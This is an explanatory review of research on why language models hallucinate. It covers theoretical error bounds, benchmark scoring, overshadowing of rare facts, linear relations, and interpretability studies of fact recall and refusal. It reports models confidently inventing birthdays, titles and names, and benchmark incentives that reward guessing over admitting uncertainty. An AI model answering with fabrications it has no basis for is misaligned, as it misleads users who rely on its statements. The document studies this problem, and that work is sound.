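In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None got it right, and DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", supposedly written at Harvard in 2005. The wrong birthdays are relation fabrications because they link Kalai to real dates, while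 the wrong titles are entity fabrications. The models probably had about equally little information in both cases, so the difference may lie mainly in the kind of answer each question called for.

### Facts that training showed once or never

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it leads to false statements even if everything in the text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them:

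1. Take a set of plausible statements, of which v are valid and f are false.
2. Turn the model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/f.
3. Test this judge on a mixture, half valid statements from the training distribution and half random false ones. Let m be the share that it gets wrong.
4. The share of false statements in the model's own output is then at least 2m − v/f − δ.

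The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Spelling follows patterns, so m is low and the bound implies only a low minimum error rate. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the judge can do no better than chance on a birthday that the training text never mentions. In that case m is close to one half, and nearly every such birthday that the model states will be wrong.

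For facts of this patternless kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, N the number of examples, and k the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, the two middle terms add up to about 1%. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

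The number of facts a model has seen only once helps estimate how many it has never seen, so these facts matter even though the model could memorize them. The idea behind this estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

Neither bound implies that one failure is more likely than the other, because the proofs treat all plausible falsehoods alike. The form of the error depends on the set of possible answers, which the theorem takes as given. Every possible birthday is a real date, so a wrong answer links a person to the wrong date, whereas almost no possible dissertation titles exist, so a wrong answer is usually an invented title. The size of the set also has a small effect on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues show that when every question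 has n possible answers, a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to about s(1 − 1/n), because some guesses are right. That is 86% of s for the seven continents and practically all of s for titles.

Other evidence also links rare facts to errors. Jung and Gonen call it well established that models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in the pretraining data. But invented references, probably the best-known entity fabrications, fit the once-seen bound badly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which first published a version of the bound, opens with the example of references to non-existent articles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that authors publicize their work, so most publications appear in many places, such as personal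 pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. Few appear only once, so the bound gives no reason to expect many errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem also assumes one right answer per question, but a request for a study on gout has many. A model could meet that request by repeating any relevant title it remembers well. Rarity probably still plays some part, because Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented a far larger share of its citations on body dysmorphic disorder than on depression.

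### Tests that reward guessing

The bounds apply to pretrained models. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

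Results from two OpenAI models show how this distorts comparisons. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give it a net score of about −56 per hundred questions, compared with about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

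Kalai and colleagues then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, about the same error rate as o4-mini's. Much of the earlier difference between the two models therefore came from how readily they guessed, not from the facts they had learned.

This incentive nominally applies to every question, but guesses succeed at very different rates. A guess is right about one time in seven for a continent, one time in 365 for a birthday, and almost never for a dissertation title. Training that rewards correct answers would therefore directly reinforce guesses from short lists, which are relation fabrications when they are wrong. It would encourage invented names mainly if the habit of always answering spreads to questions with almost no chance of a correct guess. This is an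 inference from the scoring rule, and the SimpleQA results can't test it because they don't separate the two kinds of wrong answer.

### Famous names that displace rare ones

A second family of explanations concerns what the model answers. Elazar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, distinguished two shortcuts that a model could learn from how often words occur together:

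- If it relies on which objects appear near the subject, it ignores the relation. Paul Langevin's name often appears near Marie Curie's, so such a model might name him as her husband.
- If it relies on which objects appear near the wording of the question, it ignores the subject. It would then tend to give the same country for every landmark.

Both shortcuts lead to answers found in the training text, so we should expect them to produce false relations rather than invented people, who never appear in that text alongside anything else.

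In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) describe a model that favoured a famous person over an obscure one. Their prompt described Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who had founded several companies, but the model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". To see why, they converted the model's internal state into the words it most resembled, most of which were associated with Musk. They conclude that general descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur" activate associations with the person who most often appears beside them in the training data. They call this an entity hallucination, but Musk exists, so strictly speaking the model substituted an entity rather than inventing one.

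The Ganor case is a single illustrative prompt. The statistical evidence comes from a different task, in which the model works out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "bank" in a sentence that mentions a river. In four small models, with at most about a billion parameters, error rates tended to be lower when the internal state scored as a closer match to the intended meaning (a correlation of −0.86). This supports the idea that common associations can override context, but it gives little indication of how often they lead a model to replace one person with another.

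Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a related cause in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question contains several conditions, one may dominate and the model may disregard another. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered Kim Jong Un, as if the question had mentioned only North Korea. A version of Qwen named the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a famous African researcher in machine learning.

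To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial facts built from random tokens. Pairs of facts shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one kind appeared more often than the other. The measured rate was

R = (how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question) / (how often it gives the common answer to the common question)

R rose in proportion to the logarithm of the popularity ratio, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore increased R about as much as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word "singer" is one token out of seven, so it has little weight. Larger models showed more overshadowing, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to stronger compression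 of rare facts into common patterns. They used these trends to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks, and were off by 8% on average.

Overshadowing differs from rarity because a model may have seen the overshadowed fact many times and still give the answer to a more common question. Overshadowing also predicts only relation fabrications by definition, because R counts cases where the model gives an answer that belongs to another fact, and an invented name would never raise it.

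Co-occurrence could still contribute to parts of invented names. Asked to name Yehudi Menuhin's father, a model answered "Salomon Menuhin" instead of Moshe Menuhin. The invented name joins the surname in the question to a first name that suits it. A common association between fathers' and children's surnames would explain the surname in that answer, though not the first name.

### Linear relations

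Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on when a wrong answer names something real and when it names something invented. They build on the finding that, for some relations, one simple formula approximately converts a model's representation of the subject into its representation of the object. A representation is a vector of several thousand numbers that the model computes for a piece of text. For the relation between landmarks and their countries, the formula that takes the Eiffel Tower to France should also take the Colosseum to Italy.

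The formula is an affine map:

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector and ô is the predicted vector for the object. The matrix W and the shift b are the same for every subject of a given relation.

Lu and colleagues suspect that such a map makes it easy for a model to answer without knowledge. Even for an unknown landmark, the map produces something close to a country. For a relation without a good map, the model has to rely more on what it has stored about the subject. If it has stored nothing, it has no ready answer and may be more likely to decline.

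To measure how linear a relation is, they took real subject-object pairs and used 75% of them to estimate the map. They chose the W and b that minimize

Σ‖oᵢ − (Wsᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖², with λ = 1

The first part is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large entries in W, which makes this a ridge regression. A penalty like this is useful because every relation had fewer training pairs than its vectors had dimensions. Without it, infinitely many maps would fit the training pairs equally well, and many would do badly on new pairs.

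They then tested the map on the remaining 25% of pairs with the score

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Δcos measures how much closer the map's output is to the direction of the correct answer than the subject's own vector was. In the paper's examples, Δcos was 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and for a product's maker, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

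**Made-up subjects.** The benchmark SyntHal asks about 15 relations, with 200 made-up subjects for each. Lu and colleagues assembled the subjects from lists of name parts, and a search of Wikipedia and Wikidata raised doubts about only 5 of the 3,000 prompts. They told four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer each question with a single short phrase, and counted any specific answer as a hallucination, unless the model declined. For each model, they compared the linearity of each relation with its hallucination rate. The second and third columns of the table give the results.

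| Model | Made-up subjects: share answered | Made-up subjects: correlation of Δcos with answering | Real subjects: correlation of Δcos with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.82 |

All four models answered more often when the relation was more linear. For two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.58. However, this part of the study doesn't separate real names from invented ones. It counts both the real "United States" (for Tedoso Hall) and the invented "Golan Vekstein" (for Dalete Systems) as hallucinations.

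**Real subjects.** The last column comes from a second experiment, which does compare the two failures. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 wrong answers to questions about real subjects. A language model with web search then judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning that it named an existing thing of the right type. Nike would pass as the maker of the iISO flash shoe, while Salomon Menuhin fails.

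Of the wrong answers, 80.9% were plausible, and the share was higher for more linear relations. So when these models got a linear relation wrong, they usually named something real of the right type. Linearity seems both to increase the number of answers a model gives without knowledge and to make invented names less common among its wrong answers.

However, the implausible answers include not only invented people but also "None" as someone's university and a job title at a publishing company as someone's position in a sport. Lu and colleagues therefore ran another check that comes closer to testing existence. They took only the replies that gave a specific answer and checked whether that answer was publicly attested, whatever its type. The correlations with linearity were almost the same, from 0.73 to 0.76. Some unattested names may belong to real but obscure people, especially when the answer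 names someone's parent.

An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the dataset's, so a model that correctly names a company's new chief executive could count as hallucinating if the dataset still lists the old one. Human labels matched the judge's on 83% of a sample for whether a reply was correct, wrong or declined, and on 87% for whether a wrong answer was plausible.

### Closed lists as a rival explanation

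A simpler explanation for these results is that countries and constellations form closed lists, whereas personal names are easy to make up. If so, the kind of thing a question asks for largely determines which failure can occur, and linearity may merely correlate with it.

Most of the examples fit this explanation as well as the linear one. The invented answers, Vekstein and Menuhin, are both personal names, while Scorpius and the United States come from closed lists. Nike is more informative because company names are about as easy to make up as personal ones, yet the relation is highly linear and the wrong answer was real. But one example isn't enough to decide between the explanations, especially when the company is so famous.

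Lu and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. For each relation, they measured the variety of correct answers in their dataset and checked whether linearity still helped to predict the models' behaviour. One measure was the effective number of answers:

exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of subjects with answer i. Ten equally common answers give an effective number of 10. If one of the ten accounts for 91% of subjects and the others for 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.6.

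The table shows how much of the variation each measure explained before and after adding linearity, given as adjusted R² (1 would mean a perfect prediction). The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if linearity had no effect.

| Measure of answer variety | Answering about made-up subjects: before → after | p | Plausible wrong answers about real subjects: before → after | p |
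|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | 0.52 → 0.65 | < 0.001 | 0.15 → 0.44 | < 0.001 |
| Evenness of the answers | 0.52 → 0.65 | < 0.001 | 0.16 → 0.44 | < 0.001 |
| Number of different answers (log) | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.022 | 0.31 → 0.43 | 0.010 |
| Effective number of answers (log) | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.088 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.053 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that linearity adds information beyond simple measures of the answers, but acknowledge that their controls don't fully separate the two. The first two rows are weak evidence against the closed-list explanation because neither measure captures the length of a list well. For example, a list of two equally common answers is exactly as even as a list of 200 equally common answers. The measures in the last two rows do account for length, and linearity adds less when they are the controls. When the control is the effective number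 of answers, linearity's contribution is not significant at the usual 0.05 level in either experiment.

The estimated effect of linearity hardly shrinks in that last row, but it becomes less certain, because relations with few possible answers also tend to be linear and 15 relations are too few to separate the two effects. The p-values may also be too low, because the regressions use 60 data points, one for each combination of model and relation, but the variety of correct answers for each relation is the same for all four models.

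The number of answers in a dataset is also only a rough guide to whether a list is closed. Cities form a long list, but a model that knows many of them can answer a question about a company's headquarters without inventing one. A better control would measure how easily a model could make up a believable answer.

Closed lists might produce some of the linearity. The vectors for countries probably resemble one another, so a map could output an average country for every subject and still get a high Δcos. In a check that gives this some support, Lu and colleagues replaced the full map with a single shift, the same for every subject of a relation, and still got correlations of 0.57 to 0.81 on SyntHal. But the full maps do carry some information about individual subjects. When Lu and colleagues used similar maps to predict the first token of a model's answer, for facts the model knew, the predictions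 were right 53% to 56% of the time, compared with about 20% for always predicting the relation's most common answer.

Frequency in the training data is another possible confound. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that measures of how well a linear map fits a relation help predict how often the relation's objects occur in that data. If common objects make a relation more linear and are also a model's first guesses, linearity would be correlated with wrong answers that name real entities, even if neither caused the other. Lu and colleagues list frequency among the factors they could not measure.

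They describe their findings as correlational, and say that showing a cause would require changing a model's internal representations and observing the effect on its answers. They also estimated the maps from real subjects only, and did not check whether the map for countries takes "Tedoso Hall" to the United States. An easier test would compare only relations that call for the same kind of answer, such as fathers, mothers, chief executives and superheroes' secret identities, which all call for a personal name. If linearity still predicted the share of invented names across many such relations, closed lists of possible answers could not be the reason.

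Neither explanation accounts for why some models decline to answer far more often than others. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify 200 made-up species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown ones. The possible answers were fixed, so the models could not invent one. The share of made-up species that they classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

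The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Lu and colleagues told their four models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know", the share of made-up subjects they gave answers about fell to 3.9% for Mistral and almost zero for the other three.

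## What happens inside a model when recall of a fact fails

Training can explain why a model tends to answer wrongly, but not what it computes when it gives a particular wrong answer. If invented names and false links came from different internal faults, the distinction would apply to the model's computations as well as its text. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have described two faults in how models recall facts. Understanding how successful recall works helps show whether each fault produces its own kind of error.

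### How a model recalls a fact

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adds something to a vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two components of each layer add to it:

- Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.
- An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on each token separately. MLPs seem to store much of what a model learned in training.

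Each layer changes a token's vector from x to x + a + m, where a is the combined output of the attention heads and m is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They used about 1,200 prompts for each model and found a sequence of three steps:

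1. Enrichment: early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector of the subject's last token, here the end of "Beats Music".
2. Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Extraction: attention heads in later layers use the relation to select one attribute of the subject and bring it to the last token.

Geva and colleagues observed enrichment by converting the subject's vector into its 50 highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

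Researchers found the order of the steps by blocking the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%. The rest of the prompt mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token first.

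In GPT-2, the evidence for extraction is that the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP output. Just before attention promoted the answer to first place, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The heads were therefore selecting one attribute from many rather than passing along the most prominent one.

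Enrichment may depend on different components in different models, even within one family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early MLPs impaired recall the most in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, while blocking early attention impaired it the most in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models.

### When the right attribute is missing, and when the model passes it over

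Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked which step fails when the answer is wrong. They gave three models, all now old, about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts from the ParaRel dataset, using only relations with a single right answer, such as a company's headquarters or a person's native language. They counted a hallucination whenever the most probable capitalized next token did not match the beginning of the right answer.

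To sort the errors, they used the logit lens, which ranks tokens by decoding an intermediate vector as if it came from the last layer. They applied it to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and recorded the right answer's best rank across all layers. If the answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama 2, 502 for the others), they called the error an enrichment failure, because the model had apparently not retrieved the answer. Otherwise, they called it an extraction failure, because the model had apparently retrieved the answer but not selected it.

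| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment failures because it has less general knowledge than the newer models, but this explanation doesn't fit Pythia well. Pythia was trained on the same text collection as GPT-J and was slightly less accurate, yet its share of enrichment failures was less than half as large. The shares may partly reflect how well the logit lens works on each model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it only approximates what a vector encodes, particularly in early layers.

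The 1% threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the right answer needs to reach it in only one layer. If ranks were random and independent across Llama 2's 32 layers, more than a quarter of right answers would reach the top 1% in at least one layer by chance. Ranks in neighbouring layers aren't independent, which lowers that figure, but a common answer such as "French" might rank high for almost any subject. In some of the extraction failures, therefore, the model may have retrieved nothing specific to the subject.

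### Locating the faults by patching

A high or low rank doesn't show that a component caused the error, so Yu and colleagues also intervened in the computation. For each wrong answer, they compared the model's usual run with an altered one:

1. Run the prompt normally, record every attention and MLP output, and compute y = log(P(wrong answer) / P(right answer)).
2. Add random noise to the subject's tokens, keep the noise that shifts the model towards the right answer, and record the outputs again.
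3. Exchange a single output between the two runs and measure how much the log ratio changes.

The most influential outputs came from lower-layer MLPs processing the subject in enrichment failures, and from upper-layer attention heads just before the answer in extraction failures. This pattern matches the logit-lens results and is the best evidence that the two groups differ in more than a threshold.

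The paper describes the exchange inconsistently, once as putting an output from the normal run into the noisy one and once as the reverse. The noise also did not usually make the models answer correctly. An appendix reports that the noise kept for the experiment lowered the average log ratio from 11.7 to 2.3. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong answer was still about ten times as probable as the right one. The experiment therefore located components that make an error stronger or weaker, which may not be the ones that would have to change to correct it.

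Yu and colleagues then checked whether the two groups also differed in ways that don't depend on the inner layers. These are averages over the three models:

| Measure | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with the model's wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of noise samples that did not make the model prefer the right answer | 86% | 45% |
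| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Association here is the inner product of the two names' input vectors, which is larger when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. In extraction failures, the subject was strongly associated with both answers, but more strongly with the wrong one. Noise also corrected these errors more often, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the right answer being only one step away.

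Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain in enrichment failures, but their table lists a slightly lower entropy for those failures, 4.54 against 4.76. Lower entropy means that a model spreads its probability over fewer options, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

None of this involved checking whether a wrong answer named something real. Yu and colleagues compared one token with the right answer, and most of their relations have answers that are hard to invent, such as languages, continents and countries. In a random sample of six errors by Llama 2, the enrichment failures include "Japan" as the origin of mantecadas, a Spanish pastry, and "April" as the place where a Ukrainian publication was formed. The extraction failures include "France" as the origin of a Swedish pest-control company. "April" is the wrong type of answer, but all three words refer to real things.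 A third enrichment failure gave only "New" as the location of a company's headquarters, which could be the start of a real or an invented name.

One of the six is a correct answer counted as an extraction failure. The dataset gives Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace as Germany, but he was born in Saint Petersburg, so the answer "Russia" is right.

### Errors that depend on the subject

In the closest follow-up on newer models, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted errors with a different test. They ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata triples, blocked attention to the subject, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

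Their example of an associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that training text often mentions alongside him. For an unassociated error, they imagine a model that has no information about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland. Both cities are real, so if these people exist, both errors are relation fabrications.

Associated errors looked much like correct recall. Corrupting either the subject's vector or the last token's vector strongly affected the predictions in both cases, but affected unassociated errors much less. Subject vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors, they were about 5% shorter in the middle layers of Llama 3, as one might expect if the model had fewer attributes to add.

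Cheang and colleagues link this to the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%. Llama therefore made fewer errors overall on popular subjects, but more associated errors.

Associated errors resemble correct recall partly because of how they were sorted. Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer does. They acknowledge that this explains the strong attention from subject to answer, and treat the interventions on the vectors as independent confirmation. But the two results may not be independent, because an answer that changes when the model can't attend to the subject will probably also change when the subject's vector is corrupted.

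The numbers don't support equating unassociated errors with enrichment failures. Unassociated errors made up 84% of Llama 3's errors and 86% of Mistral's, while enrichment failures made up 22% of Llama 2's. Besides using different prompts and models, the studies tested different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether the model had retrieved the right answer, while Cheang and colleagues tested whether the answer it gave depended on the subject. The cutoff for dependence was the average for correct answers, so an error could also count as unassociated while depending on the subject as much as many correct answers do.

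Cheang and colleagues found much higher entropy for unassociated errors, which agrees with the text of Yu and colleagues' paper but not with its table. In their example, the model is prompted for the name of someone's father and spreads its probability over many names. A model could invent a person in response to such a prompt, but Cheang and colleagues only compared the answers with Wikidata's and did not check whether the wrong answers named real entities.

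A similar division appears when the model is given a fact instead of having to recall it. Li, Han and colleagues (*Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, 2026) gave Llama 2 7B 5,000 questions about films, along with the facts needed to answer them, written as triples. They measured how much the model's attention concentrated on the triples linking the question to the answer, and how closely its internal vectors matched the supplied facts.

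Wrong answers correlated weakly with a poorer match (0.15 in magnitude) and hardly at all with concentrated attention (0.05). Li and colleagues interpret concentrated attention as taking a shortcut, but for these one-step questions, the triple linking the question to the answer is the fact the model needs. They identified errors by comparing answers with the expected ones, so this study does not separate real names from invented ones either.

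### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could also behave differently because it detects early on that a name is unfamiliar. Testing this requires finding that information in the residual stream, where single numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing.

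Ferrando and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They used basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, and divided them by whether the model could recall their attributes. They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

s_unknown = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

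The score for known entities is the same subtraction in reverse order. A feature that responded to 90% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would have an s_unknown of 0.8. To find features that worked for every type of entity, Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. In the smaller Gemma model, the best features appeared in the middle layers, and scores levelled off around layer 9 of 26.

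The chosen "unknown" feature was active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". But unknown-entity features were also more active than usual on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The features therefore seem to respond to names the model doesn't recognize, whether or not the entities exist, and could not by themselves separate invented entities from obscure ones.

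Ferrando and colleagues next changed the features' strength while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question. Changing the model's weights so that it could no longer write to that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known feature reduced them slightly, and in one example led the model to supply details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. Strengthening the unknown feature also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

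The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before any chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal the base model already had.

These features also affect the recall sequence. Some attention heads that extract attributes paid more attention to known entities than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown feature at the name of a known entity, these heads paid less attention to it. An unfamiliar name can therefore weaken extraction as well as enrichment. Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that attention also failed to pick out the right answer in enrichment failures. The two faults are therefore not independent, even if one often occurs alone.

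Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching the replies for common refusal phrases. They did not check whether the replies that gave an answer named real things.

### Refusing by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of the model out of 30 million features, used it to trace which features influenced an answer, and tested the results by changing those features in the original model.

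Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names seem to strengthen it. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball".

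To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". If this account is right, a model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to suppress refusal but the model doesn't have the particular fact.

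A naturally occurring error that the researchers studied fits this account. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, the model declined until they strengthened the same features.

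The Karpathy answer is a relation fabrication because the author and the paper both exist, and Lindsey and colleagues established that other people wrote the paper. They don't report whether the answers they induced about Batson named real papers. Knowing that would have been more informative than knowing that the sports they induced for Batkin are real.

Some of Lindsey and colleagues' interventions also failed. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that did have an effect were large compared with the features' usual activity. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are a biased sample of successes.

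Refusal does not seem to be the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, many of them about events after the training data ended. Of the questions about these later events that each model did not answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5%, Qwen3 1.7B refused only about a third, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. Qwen refused no questions about earlier events, though it got more than half of them wrong.

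Using a sparse autoencoder on Qwen, Kazei found several features associated with refusals but no equivalent for wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers tracked the topic or phrasing of the question. He concludes that Qwen answers by default and refusal is the exception, the reverse of what the earlier studies found in Gemma and Claude. He attributes the difference to training after pretraining. This is plausible, since the Llama 3 developers describe training their models to refuse questions they would answer wrongly, but Qwen, Gemma and Claude differ in many other ways. The autoencoder also captured only about half of the variation in Qwen's internal vectors, so it could have missed a feature for wrong answers.

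Kazei's interventions help separate the choice to answer from the content of the answer. He pushed Qwen's internal vector towards or away from refusal just before the first word of the reply. The table shows the results for the strongest push in each direction, with 30 questions per row.

| Original reply | Pushed away from refusal | Pushed towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 77% became wrong answers | 100% remained refusals |
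| Wrong answer | 10% became refusals | 30% became refusals |
| Correct answer | 93% remained correct | 53% remained correct |

Pushing the model's internal vector towards refusal made every reply that was originally wrong open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but most of these replies still went on to give an answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the vector produced about the same share of refusals, so the push seems to control little beyond how a reply begins. When the vector was pushed away from refusal, the model mostly gave wrong answers, which suggests that it had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

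Kazei labelled each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal, so the results don't distinguish wrong answers that name a real actor from those that invent one. The experiment still makes it less likely that one mechanism decides both whether a model answers without knowledge and what it makes up when it does. Suppressing refusal allows errors, but something else must determine whether those errors are invented names or false links.

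### Can each fault be matched to one kind of error?

The obvious proposal is that failed enrichment produces invented entities and failed extraction produces false relations. None of these studies tested it, because none systematically recorded whether the wrong answers named real entities. There are still reasons to take the proposal seriously, and they are stronger for the claim about extraction.

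If a model retrieves real attributes of a subject but selects the wrong one, its answer will usually be something real, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace. The same is true of other errors that come from names occurring together in training text. Yu and colleagues also observed that in many extraction failures, the relation seemed to have no effect on the answer, which was something closely associated with the subject or sometimes the subject itself.

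The argument for the enrichment half is that a model without any attributes of the subject still has to continue the sentence, and can rely only on the wording of the prompt and on what answers of that type usually look like. If the question asks for a person, a made-up combination of first name and surname may seem as likely as any real one. The invented chief executive "Golan Vekstein" could have arisen this way. Yu and colleagues also describe answers in enrichment failures as often nonsensical, but a nonsensical answer, such as "April", can still name something that exists.

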